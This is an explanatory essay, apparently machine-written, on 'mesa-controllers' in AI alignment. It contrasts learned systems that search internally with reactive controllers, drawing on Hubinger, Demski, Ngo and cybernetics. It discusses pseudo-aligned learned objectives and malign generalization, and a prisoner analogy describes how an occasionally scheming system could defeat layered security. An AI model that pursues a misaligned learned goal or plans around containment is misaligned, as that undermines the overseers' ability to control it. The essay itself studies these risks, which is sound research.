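# Mesa-controllers: learned goal pursuit without internal search

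## Background: trained agents and the definition of a learned optimizer

A mesa-controller is a trained system that steers events toward some outcome without comparing alternative plans. A homing missile works similarly, although engineers design its guidance by hand. It continually senses where the target is and turns toward it, without listing possible routes and choosing among them. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers use it mostly in contrast to "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that searches through options internally and picks the one that scores best on its own objective. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that search in this way. It is much less settled whether systems that steer without searching deserve the same worry.

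Both terms describe what a training process leaves behind, so training has to come first.

### How reinforcement learning produces an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. In the standard setup, which Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It can be a lookup table, a short formula or a neural network with billions of parameters. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot in a maze does, and the policy then has to choose actions based on observations, perhaps with some memory of earlier ones.

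The aim is a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, which practitioners measure by the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after fifteen steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after seventeen, so the quicker route earns slightly more. An agent with γ = 0 is called myopic because only the immediate reward matters to its return.

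The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it sticks to its policy. Q(s, a) is the same thing for taking a particular action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent rarely knows these numbers and has to estimate them, and a neat fact makes this possible one step at a time: the return from one state equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state. Hence the update rule

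V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the state that came next and η is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate is 0.50, the step brought no reward, the next state has an estimate of 0.80, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The bracket comes to 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, and the estimate rises to 0.522. After many such updates, value spreads backwards from the rewarding states to the states that lead to them.

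The rule needs no knowledge of how the environment works, because the agent only has to land in s′ and look up a number. Methods of this sort are called model-free. Model-based methods instead learn to predict which state and reward will follow each action, then use the predictions to compute a policy, for instance by looking ahead through possible futures. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, puts this division first in its taxonomy of the field. Among model-free methods, value-based ones such as Q-learning estimate Q and take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods adjust it with the help of a learned value estimate.

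Model-based learning tends to need less experience than model-free learning, which matters when the experience comes from a real robot. But model-free methods are the practical choice for language models, because language is too complicated to model as an environment (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Policy-based and actor-critic methods dominate in language model training, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). So the most widely used AI systems are trained with reinforcement learning procedures that do no planning, but a large enough network trained this way might still learn to plan internally.

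### Training selects a policy for its results

A simple policy-based method runs the current policy, records the agent's actions and the reward that followed, and adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely in similar situations. It repeats this millions of times. No step writes a goal into the network. The reward is a number that helps set the size and direction of each adjustment, and it plays no part in the policy's computation once training stops.

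*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward, though people often assume it does. Its example is a robot that gets reward for putting trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which concern trash and bins, and so reinforces habits such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of view. It would also strengthen thoughts about the reward signal, but only if they were already present and driving the action.

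Turner argues that training need not produce agents that aim at the score, even though it keeps the agents that score highest. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that aim at genetic fitness. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever coincides with reward during training. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal square, and the goal is the only red thing in the training environment, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

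Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, the family just described. The limit matters because some algorithms have been proven to converge on the reward-maximizing policy, though only under conditions that no real-world agent could meet, such as trying every action in every situation.

A more recent essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), generalizes the point. Training strengthens whichever internal patterns cause rewarded behaviour, and quite different patterns can cause the same behaviour. A system might seek reward, seek something else and collect reward as a means to it, or follow a patchwork of narrow habits that each work in part of the training environment. All of these could fit the training equally well, in which case the one that emerges depends on other things, such as what the network could already do and which patterns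 are simpler to encode.

### The search-based definition

The vocabulary for describing what training produces comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The candidates, the score, and the procedure that uses the score to choose among them must all be inside the system.

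Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, meets the definition because it searches possible parameter settings for better ones. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to score candidates the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return. Sometimes the network that gradient descent produces is also an optimizer. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is its mesa-objective. The prefix is a play on "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process, while a meta-optimizer is one level above and tunes it.

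The programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to work during training. This creates two separate alignment problems. Outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective.

Suppose agents are trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors will do as well in training as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but is not guaranteed to agree elsewhere.

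*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically runs, and not by its behaviour. Its example is a bottle cap, taken from an earlier essay by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap has been optimized to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do this. The optimizer is the person who considered possible tools for the job and chose the cap.

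*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still defines a mesa-optimizer as a model that itself performs an optimization, such as searching for a good answer by planning, and extends the idea to networks trained only to predict the next word.

### A searcher and a reactive rule

A bottle cap is an easy case because it does almost nothing. A harder case is a robot on an open five-by-five grid with a lamp on another square. The robot can move one square east, west, north or south, and the task ends when it reaches the lamp. Here are two short programs that choose its next move.

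```
SEARCHER(robot, lamp):
    best_plan, best_score = none, -infinity
    for plan in every sequence of 8 moves:
        path  = simulate(robot, plan)
        score = -(moves until path reaches lamp)
                # -infinity if it never does
        if score > best_score:
            best_plan, best_score = plan, score
    return first move of best_plan

REACTOR(robot, lamp):
    if lamp is further east:   return EAST
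    if lamp is further west:   return WEST
    if lamp is further north:  return NORTH
    return SOUTH
```

SEARCHER is an optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines the term. Its candidates are the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, its objective is the line of code that computes the score, and its loop keeps the sequence with the best score. REACTOR makes at most three comparisons. It doesn't consider candidates, simulate the future or compute a score.

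Yet both take a shortest path to the lamp every time. If SEARCHER lists its plans in the order east, west, north, south, the two programs make the same move in all 600 possible arrangements of robot and lamp. Watching them on this grid would therefore not tell them apart, and training based on reward alone would not favor either. But if an obstacle sits on the square between the robot and a lamp to its east, REACTOR pushes against it forever, while SEARCHER walks round it, as long as its simulation includes the obstacle.

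This is roughly why Hubinger wanted a definition based on a model's internals. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the podcast Filan hosts, Hubinger argued that a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can produce identical results in training and then generalize very differently. Since training behaviour can't distinguish the two, predicting how a model will generalize depends on knowing which kind of internals the training process favours. That question makes sense only if one can say what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected mildly that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers understood little about how networks work inside. Hubinger conceded both points.

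### When training would favour search

A structural definition at least lets us ask when search would help. Hubinger and colleagues note that it wouldn't help with tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. The best chess programs of the time had tree search built in by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well without it would have to learn something similar.

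They give a small model of the trade-off. Let P be the optimization power available to the base optimizer, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose the environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a system that can do x bits of optimization for itself at run time uses up f(x) of the budget. The rest has to be spread over all N situations, whereas the system can bring its full x to whichever situation it meets. The power applied to each situation is then

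(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. To see the shape of it, set f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 20 situations the best x is 10, which gives 505 bits per situation against 500 with no search at all, so search is hardly worth the trouble. With 200 situations the best x is 100, which gives 100 bits against 50. The more varied the world, the more it pays to build something that works out its own answers.

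Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy is especially doubtful, since REACTOR handles 600 situations with one rule. Where one simple rule covers a very wide range of cases, the pressure toward search that the formula describes may never arise. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to favour stored heuristics and a penalty on program length to favour search, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than the turn-by-turn solution of one long maze.

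So it is quite possible for training to produce capable systems that do not search. Hubinger and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a learned system that is not an optimizer might not push its objective to harmful extremes. If so, they suggest, it may be better to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising than to try to align them. But their underlying worry, they write in a footnote, is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

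REACTOR shows why the footnote matters. It reaches the lamp from every square, follows the lamp if somebody moves it, and would walk just as reliably to the wrong object if its sensor misidentified that object as the lamp. By the 2019 definition it has no mesa-objective, so strictly speaking it cannot be inner-misaligned. What does a definition based on search leave out, and does that matter for safety?

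## Selection, control and the definition of a mesa-controller

A definition based on search leaves out most of what engineers call control. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made this point in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a reply published in the same month as the paper on learned optimization. Demski thought that people were using "optimizer" for two different kinds of process, and was not convinced that Hubinger and colleagues were right to include only one of them.

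### Two kinds of optimization

A selection process tries options and keeps the best. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a candidate solution and gets a score for it, then returns a single answer. It can try any candidate in the space, and trying one does not change how good the next one is. Because only the final answer matters, a bad candidate wastes only the time spent checking it.

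A controller gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path and adjusts it using partial information from its sensors. Each adjustment affects both where the flight ends and which adjustments are still possible, and the full result is known only when the missile can no longer change course.

This makes control harder to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of the field's idea of an optimizer, proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For a selection process, the space is explicit. SEARCHER, the planning program from the five-by-five grid, has 65,536 possible plans. If the lamp is two squares east and one north of the robot, the shortest route takes three moves, and 3,072 of the plans follow a route of that length. That is 3 in 64, or about 4.4 bits of optimization.

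REACTOR, the rule-based program, takes one of the same routes, but the number of bits depends on what an observer assumes the robot might have done instead. Compared with a robot that moves at random, it is again 4.4 bits. Compared with robots that pick a direction and keep going, it is infinite, because none of them ever reaches the lamp. The observer also has to supply the score, since REACTOR doesn't contain one.

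### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski went through a series of cases to see where something starts to look like an agent.

| Case | Senses and acts | Explicit target | Model of its surroundings | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | usually | no | no |
| Plant | yes | none apparent | not obviously | no |
| Guided missile | yes | yes | simple: where the target is | probably not |
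| Chess program | yes | yes | the rules of the game | yes |

Under the 2019 definition, only the chess program is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Demski sees a plant as a very complex thermostat that achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment, and therefore as a much more powerful optimizer than a bottle cap.

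The missile is the most awkward case. It has a model of where the target is and an objective within that model, and it calculates its next adjustment from a formula. Demski was not sure that real missiles work this way. The missile has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense only because it doesn't compare alternatives. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but didn't say exactly where.

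One of the 2019 paper's authors explained in a reply why they had insisted on search. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument. The author added that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be better, because behaviour does the damage, but they had not managed to find one.

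Demski answered that missile-like controllers could be fairly simple, so a training process could produce them. Some safeguards might also not work against them. For example, a method that prevented mesa-optimizers by limiting the processing power available for internal search might not stop a controller that needs little processing power.

### Search inside control, and control inside search

A chess program is a controller because it plays one real game and can't take moves back. It chooses each move by selection, examining a great many possible continuations. Demski thought that using selection in this way was the best known method for building very powerful controllers.

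Such a system can succeed as a selector, by finding an option that scores high according to its own model, and still fail as a controller, because things turn out badly in the world. If SEARCHER's simulation leaves out an obstacle between the robot and the lamp, the program will find a plan with the best possible score and push against the obstacle forever, exactly as REACTOR does. Demski compares these two standards of success to a map and the territory it describes.

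John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a similar distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). To find the heaviest rock in a pile, one can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each rock, put the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet will be useful for other questions later, but a badly calibrated scale, a corrupted entry or a mix-up over which rock is which can lead to the wrong answer. The direct method needs only a working balance. Similarly, many feedback controllers do well even when the engineer's model of the system is a bit wrong.

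Control also occurs inside search. A good search algorithm uses the results so far to decide what to test next. Each test uses computing time that the algorithm can't get back, so choosing the tests is a control problem. Some algorithms build a model of which regions of the space tend to score well and draw new candidates from it. When each test takes enough computing time, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative next test. The controller inside the original search then runs a search of its own.

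Demski tried to define the distinction between selection and control precisely and didn't succeed. Getting a perfect score for every option doesn't distinguish selection from control, because gradient descent is a selection process that usually works with imperfect scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later options doesn't distinguish them either. A gambler at a row of slot machines with fixed odds has the same options on every pull but still faces a control problem, because every pull costs money.

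The most promising idea was that a selection process needs only a good end result, while for a controller every outcome along the way counts. But by that criterion natural selection, which Demski considers an obvious case of selection, looks more like control. Demski suggested that selection and control may be more like two ways of analysing a system than two kinds of system, and admitted still being somewhat confused.

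A commenter who works on control systems thought Demski had made control sound like a poor substitute for search. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, the commenter argued, a controller doesn't need to test sequences of "on" and "off". It can turn the heater on when the water is too cold and off when it is too hot. In the commenter's view, search is for cases where the actions that lead toward the goal are not yet known. Demski replied that search works best with a good model of the situation. The extreme case is chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden, but this knowledge doesn't provide a formula for choosing moves.

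### The term "mesa-controller"

In an August 2020 post, Demski applied the distinction between selection and control to learned systems. The post came out of a discussion of reinforcement learning agents that kept improving at a task after their weights had stopped changing. This improvement was not evidence of search, though some people took it as evidence of mesa-optimization. Demski allowed that the agents might be quite thermostat-like, using simple heuristics to move toward a goal.

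*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), also by Demski, restates the definitions. "Mesa-searcher" is Demski's name for a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. A mesa-controller is any learned system whose strategy effectively steers toward an objective. Mesa-controllers include mesa-searchers, thermostat-like strategies, and systems that have memorized interventions that work.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, couldn't see what this definition excluded, since any highly competent policy seems to qualify. He would rather just say "competent policy", and add where necessary that some competent policies search, some learn, and some do neither. On this view, mesa-controllers are the default and hardly need a special name.

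Demski then added the condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. This excludes, for example, a system that is very good at answering questions and treats each one as a separate job. Its answers might be misaligned, but they wouldn't systematically push the world in any particular direction. Excluding such a system seems right, but Demski didn't define "totally myopic" and said only that there may be several reasonable definitions.

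The obvious definitions of "myopic" do badly on REACTOR. If a myopic system is one that doesn't consider the future, then REACTOR and every thermostat are totally myopic, and requiring a mesa-controller to be non-myopic excludes the cases the term was supposed to add. If a myopic system is one trained only on immediate reward (a discount factor of zero), the requirement still excludes too much, because an agent that got a point for each step toward the lamp could learn to behave exactly like REACTOR and would reach the lamp just as reliably.

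REACTOR probably differs from the question-answerer in that its actions build on each other in the world, since each step leaves the robot better placed for the next. But this is close to saying that REACTOR steers and the question-answerer does not, when the condition was meant to help define steering.

The wide definition is useful for saying what alignment research should guard against. The interesting cases for comparison with mesa-optimizers are those without search, so "mesa-controller" on its own will mean only those cases.

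### From brute force to a lookup table

Demski had another reason for not relying on search, which is that it has no clear boundary. Suppose a farmer has 100 metres of fence to enclose three sides of a rectangular field, with a river along the fourth side, and wants the largest possible area. If the two sides that run back from the river are each x metres long, the area is x(100 − 2x). Here are several ways to find the best x, following Demski's continuum:

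1. Brute force: try every x from 0 to 50 in steps of one centimetre, about 5,000 of them, and keep the best.
2. Heuristic search: start somewhere sensible and keep stepping in whichever direction the area grows, so that most candidates never come up.
3. Methods that exploit the structure of the problem but still iterate. Binary search checks whether the area is rising or falling at the midpoint of the range and discards half, which takes 13 checks. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature. At x = 10 these are 60 and −4, so it moves by 15 and lands on 25 straight away (on a less convenient curve it would need several rounds).
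4. Calculus: the area stops growing where 100 − 4x = 0, so x = 25. For any length of fence, the answer is a quarter of it.
5. A few stored rules, such as "for 90 to 110 metres of fence, use 25".
6. A table with the best x for every length of fence.

All six give 25 metres. Brute force is clearly search and the table clearly isn't, but the boundary could plausibly go in several places between them. Demski proposes including them all and leaving the question unanswered.

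People disagree about what counts as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning one. Gradient descent typically evaluates millions on a realistic problem, while Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, evaluates none. By this measure, human problem-solving is not very search-like, because people might consider a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies.

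Wentworth, commenting on that post, used "search" differently, to mean a process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. In Wentworth's view, the better search processes do very little enumeration. By this definition, humans search very well. So two people can agree about everything that happens in a system and still disagree about whether it searches.

*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tried to define search tightly enough to help researchers look for it inside networks, but ended with a definition too broad to be useful. It also noted that many algorithms that fit the definition don't suggest any overarching goal. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger had already called optimization notoriously difficult to define.

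Demski argues that the distinction between mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers should not matter much for safety. If the two are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same whatever the algorithm. If mesa-controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem, which is no reason to exclude them from its definition.

I think the argument is valid, but much depends on what "equally effective" means. SEARCHER and REACTOR are equally effective on an open grid but very unequal once there is an obstacle. A controller that matches a searcher on every test may still do worse when something unexpected happens, as it often does in the most alarming scenarios. The disagreement is therefore about how far a system without search can stay competent outside its training conditions.

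Demski also asks why anyone would expect a badly misaligned mesa-controller, since this would seem to require a network to memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it never trained on. Demski answers that realistic non-search strategies will be compressed rather than stored as lookup tables, and a simple strategy that works on the training examples can generalize in the wrong direction elsewhere.

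Demski also gives a counterargument, which I find harder to dismiss. If a system has no explicitly represented objective and learns one misaligned habit, there is little reason to expect its other habits to be misaligned in the same direction. Without something like a stored goal to coordinate its behaviour, it might do many slightly wrong things that don't serve any common goal. Demski still treats mesa-control as the general thing to prevent, but allows that a definition based on explicitly represented values may be more useful in practice. Requiring a stored goal is different from requiring search, and the guided missile does have a stored goal.

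### Is "mesa-optimizer" too narrow?

Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) gives another argument against the search-based definition. Humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. Yet most of what people do, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job, doesn't involve comparing options against an explicit objective. Barnett suspects that the brain considers at most three or four alternatives for each action and that earlier heuristics mostly determine the choice. If humans don't meet the definition but can still be dangerous, then a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer.

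Barnett's other example is a small network that plays a maze game with chests and keys. The network learns to go to the nearest key because that is a good proxy for getting the reward. It can follow a wall until a key comes into view and then head for it, without any internal search. Barnett prefers to talk about "malign generalization", which happens when a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment that is worse than total failure.

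A commenter asked for realistic examples of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett didn't have any ready and gave about a 50% chance of writing some up. In January 2020, a post on the subject followed, using a lunar lander as its example.

The same commenter found the claim about humans hard to believe, since the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Another commenter used an analogy about prisoners to argue that a system that searches only occasionally can be nearly as dangerous as one that searches all the time. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol would walk through an open door but otherwise reads books and chats. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. Psychologically Bob resembles Carol, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. Five layers of security that are each 90% reliable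 will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Alice and Bob will each engineer a situation in which all five fail at once.

The analogy seems to me a good answer to Barnett's point about humans, but it doesn't apply to the key-seeking network, which has no planning period. Rohin Shah replied that it also leaves a practical problem, because people who accept the search-based definition may try to solve inner alignment by finding the objective in the network's weights and checking it. He doubted that this would work on systems like Bob.

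Hubinger called the issue one of the major open questions about inner alignment, and guessed that all the most worrying models do some sort of internal search, at least to the extent that humans do. If so, that could be good news, because researchers could separate a model into parts and study them.

Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, conceded more. The paper conflates two claims, which Mikulik separated. Mikulik was happy to drop the first, that agents are well described as optimizers, but kept the second, that a system's own goals will in general differ from the criterion that selected it, however those goals are best described. Humans are not a counterexample to the second claim. But Mikulik didn't want to go as far as adopting the term "malign generalization", because it leaves out goals, and solutions will probably need some theory of how agents are structured.

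Shah sorted the worries into three levels. At the most general level, a learned system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way. At the middle level, it generalizes badly in a way that can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal other than the base objective. At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function. Shah thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about the most specific level, and wanted them to worry about the middle one and test their proposed solutions against it. Mikulik agreed, and admitted to usually meaning the middle level by "mesa-optimiser".

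Misaligned mesa-controllers belong at the middle level. Whether they deserve concern depends on whether we can say precisely what it means for a system that doesn't search to have a goal, and on whether such trained systems exist.

### Goals without a utility function

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes thinking of goals as goal-models. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world-model, but it represents how an agent wants the world to be. The agent acts on the goal by moving the world toward that state. A utility function instead takes any state of the world and returns a number. Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, since they cover every possible outcome but usually depend on simple features, and goal-models as local but deep.

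Ngo's example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. The architect has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together, but may have no sensible answer to whether a 30% chance of one cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another. Similarly, a rocket that is locked onto a target keeps checking whether it is on track and corrects its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

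A commenter on the post pointed out that decision transformers work a little like this. A decision transformer learns to predict sequences of play. To make it act, a user specifies that the player eventually wins, then samples the moves the model predicts such a player would make. It plays decently without a utility function, but a drawback of lacking one is that it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the specified outcome.

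The proposal works best when it is easy to tell which actions lead toward the ideal. A thermostat has one quantity to correct. REACTOR has two, and on an open grid it can correct them in either order. But if an obstacle is in the way, every route to the lamp may begin with a step away from it, and an agent whose rule only reduces its distance from the lamp will never take that step.

Ngo accepts a limit of this sort. A chief executive can be said to keep a company on a stable upward path, but a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer toward it, so the student first has to select among plans by how likely they are to succeed. One commenter thought that even the student's choice was control by Demski's standards, because the student gets only one career. For the commenter, selection was more like what a dancer does by learning half a dozen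 dances, performing them all for a coach and competing with the one the coach likes best.

People may select their goals in an outer loop and pursue them by control in an inner one. Ngo suggests that there may be another controller outside both. People have ideas about themselves, such as being good, successful or loved, and they adjust their lives to keep those ideas true. They choose goals and plans that fit these ideas and avoid evidence that doesn't. Selection would then serve a control process that keeps their identity stable.

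This idea is interesting but still undeveloped. Ngo calls the notion of a goal-model "fairly inchoate" and offers no experiments. When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo answered that they must fit earlier identities and ultimately depend on what earned neurochemical rewards in the past. On this account, a learning process shapes identities, and evolution, which Demski counts as selection, shapes the learning process, so which loop counts as outermost depends on how far back one traces.

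If some trained systems turn out to be built this way, their goals will be harder to identify than the 2019 framework suggests. Such a system might search skilfully for plans while its top level only keeps it close to some learned standard, and the objective of each search would change with the task. A researcher who found the search and identified its objective would know what the system was trying to do at that moment, but not what it would try to do next.

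## Goal-directedness as reaching the same end despite disturbance

Decades before anyone trained a large network, engineers and philosophers tried to define what it means for a missile or an animal to have a goal without referring to anything in its mind. Under most of their definitions, roughly, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. This kind of definition suits mesa-controllers because it doesn't require search, so REACTOR qualifies as easily as SEARCHER. But a marble in a bowl also qualifies, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed, and philosophers have since tried to revise the definition to exclude it.

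### Torpedoes, guns and survival

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

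Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, so the flight of a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock moves in an orderly way but toward no final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose but can also fire it at random, whereas purpose is intrinsic to how a target-seeking torpedo works.

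They conceded that this was vague and made it more precise by tying purpose to negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's errors along the way. They then separated feedback systems that predict from those that don't. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. This prediction doesn't require search, since the cat can extrapolate one path without comparing it with others.

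Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines goal-directedness by a pattern of dependence called directive correlation, rather than by a feedback mechanism. The definition involves a response R, a circumstance E at the same moment, and a later outcome G. R is directively correlated with E if some earlier variable C influences both and, for every value of C within some range, R and E match in the way that brings about G. For an anti-aircraft gun, C is the plane's earlier position and speed, E is its position and motion when the gun fires, R is the gunner's aim at that moment, and G is a hit. Had the plane been further north, the gunner would have aimed further north and still hit it. A gunner who fires at a fixed point and hits the plane by luck also achieves G, but the aim is not directively correlated with the plane's position and motion.

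In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the few quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for an animal to live. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there. He connected this with stability, calling a region of states stable if a system that starts anywhere in the region stays in it. The target of adaptive behaviour is therefore a range of states, any of which will do.

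Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, out of four units that disturbed one another. Whenever a unit's needle went past its limit, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and this repeated until the whole machine settled. In Demski's terms, this is control with a crude selection process attached, because the homeostat goes through wirings one at a time and keeps the first stable one.

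### Nagel's account and McShea's measurements

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the most detailed account, first in 1961 and again in the 1970s. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets it out formally. A system S has parts A, B and C, each of which can be in various states, and G is a state of the whole system. When S is in G, Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take S out of G with the other parts unchanged. S is directively organized toward G if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change so as to keep S in G or bring it back. Changes in the environment can also count as a source of variation.

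Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If someone drinks a lot or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the concentration is back near 90%. Such a system is plastic, because it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent, because it compensates for whatever pushes it away from that goal. Both properties come in degrees, depending on the range of changes the system can handle.

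Nagel added a third condition to deal with the marble. The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so only the connection makes them match. Nagel argued that for a marble in a bowl, physical law alone ties the restoring force to the displacement, so the two are not independent.

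Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. The biologist Daniel McShea had already proposed that goal-directed things move within a larger "field" that guides them, such as a chemical gradient or the sound of a ship. The measurements don't depend on that theory. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where G (here a number, not a goal state) is how many moves took the system closer to the goal, N is how many moves it made, and R is the share of moves that would have been toward the goal by chance. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a line relating path length to starting distance. If each extra metre of starting distance adds 2.5 metres to the path, Q is 0.4. On an open grid, REACTOR scores 1 on both.

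Lee and McShea applied the first formula to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. The bacteria swim straight for a while, tumble into a random new direction, and swim again. Their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Through most of the channel their persistence was only about 0.04. With R at 0.5, this means that about 52% of their half-second moves were toward the higher concentration. The bacteria show that a simple mechanism can be enough to pursue a goal, since they reach the higher concentration without aiming for it.

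### Target sets and basins

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) brought a similar idea into AI alignment. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. The system includes both whatever is doing the optimizing and whatever it acts on, so a crew building a house forms an optimizing system together with the bricks and the site. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day.

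Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. Someone can overwrite its current estimate while it is running, and it will still converge on the same answer. Most programs would crash or return a wrong result. Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
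- Duality is how clearly it divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it otherwise as effective. Changing a few memory cells in a robot might do this. No such change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

More formally, let B be the basin, T a much smaller set of states inside it, and F(x, t) the state that a system starting in x has reached after time t. Then T is a target set if, for every x in B, F(x, t) is in T from some time onward. The clause about perturbations adds that if a disturbance moves the system from x to another state in B, it still ends up in T. A reviewer on the forum where Flint published the essay pointed out that this clause is redundant, since every state in B already leads to T, and that the definition is close to what mathematicians call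 an attractor. The clause is redundant for a single disturbance, but if disturbances keep coming, a system can stay in B forever without reaching T.

### How many bits does a heater remove?

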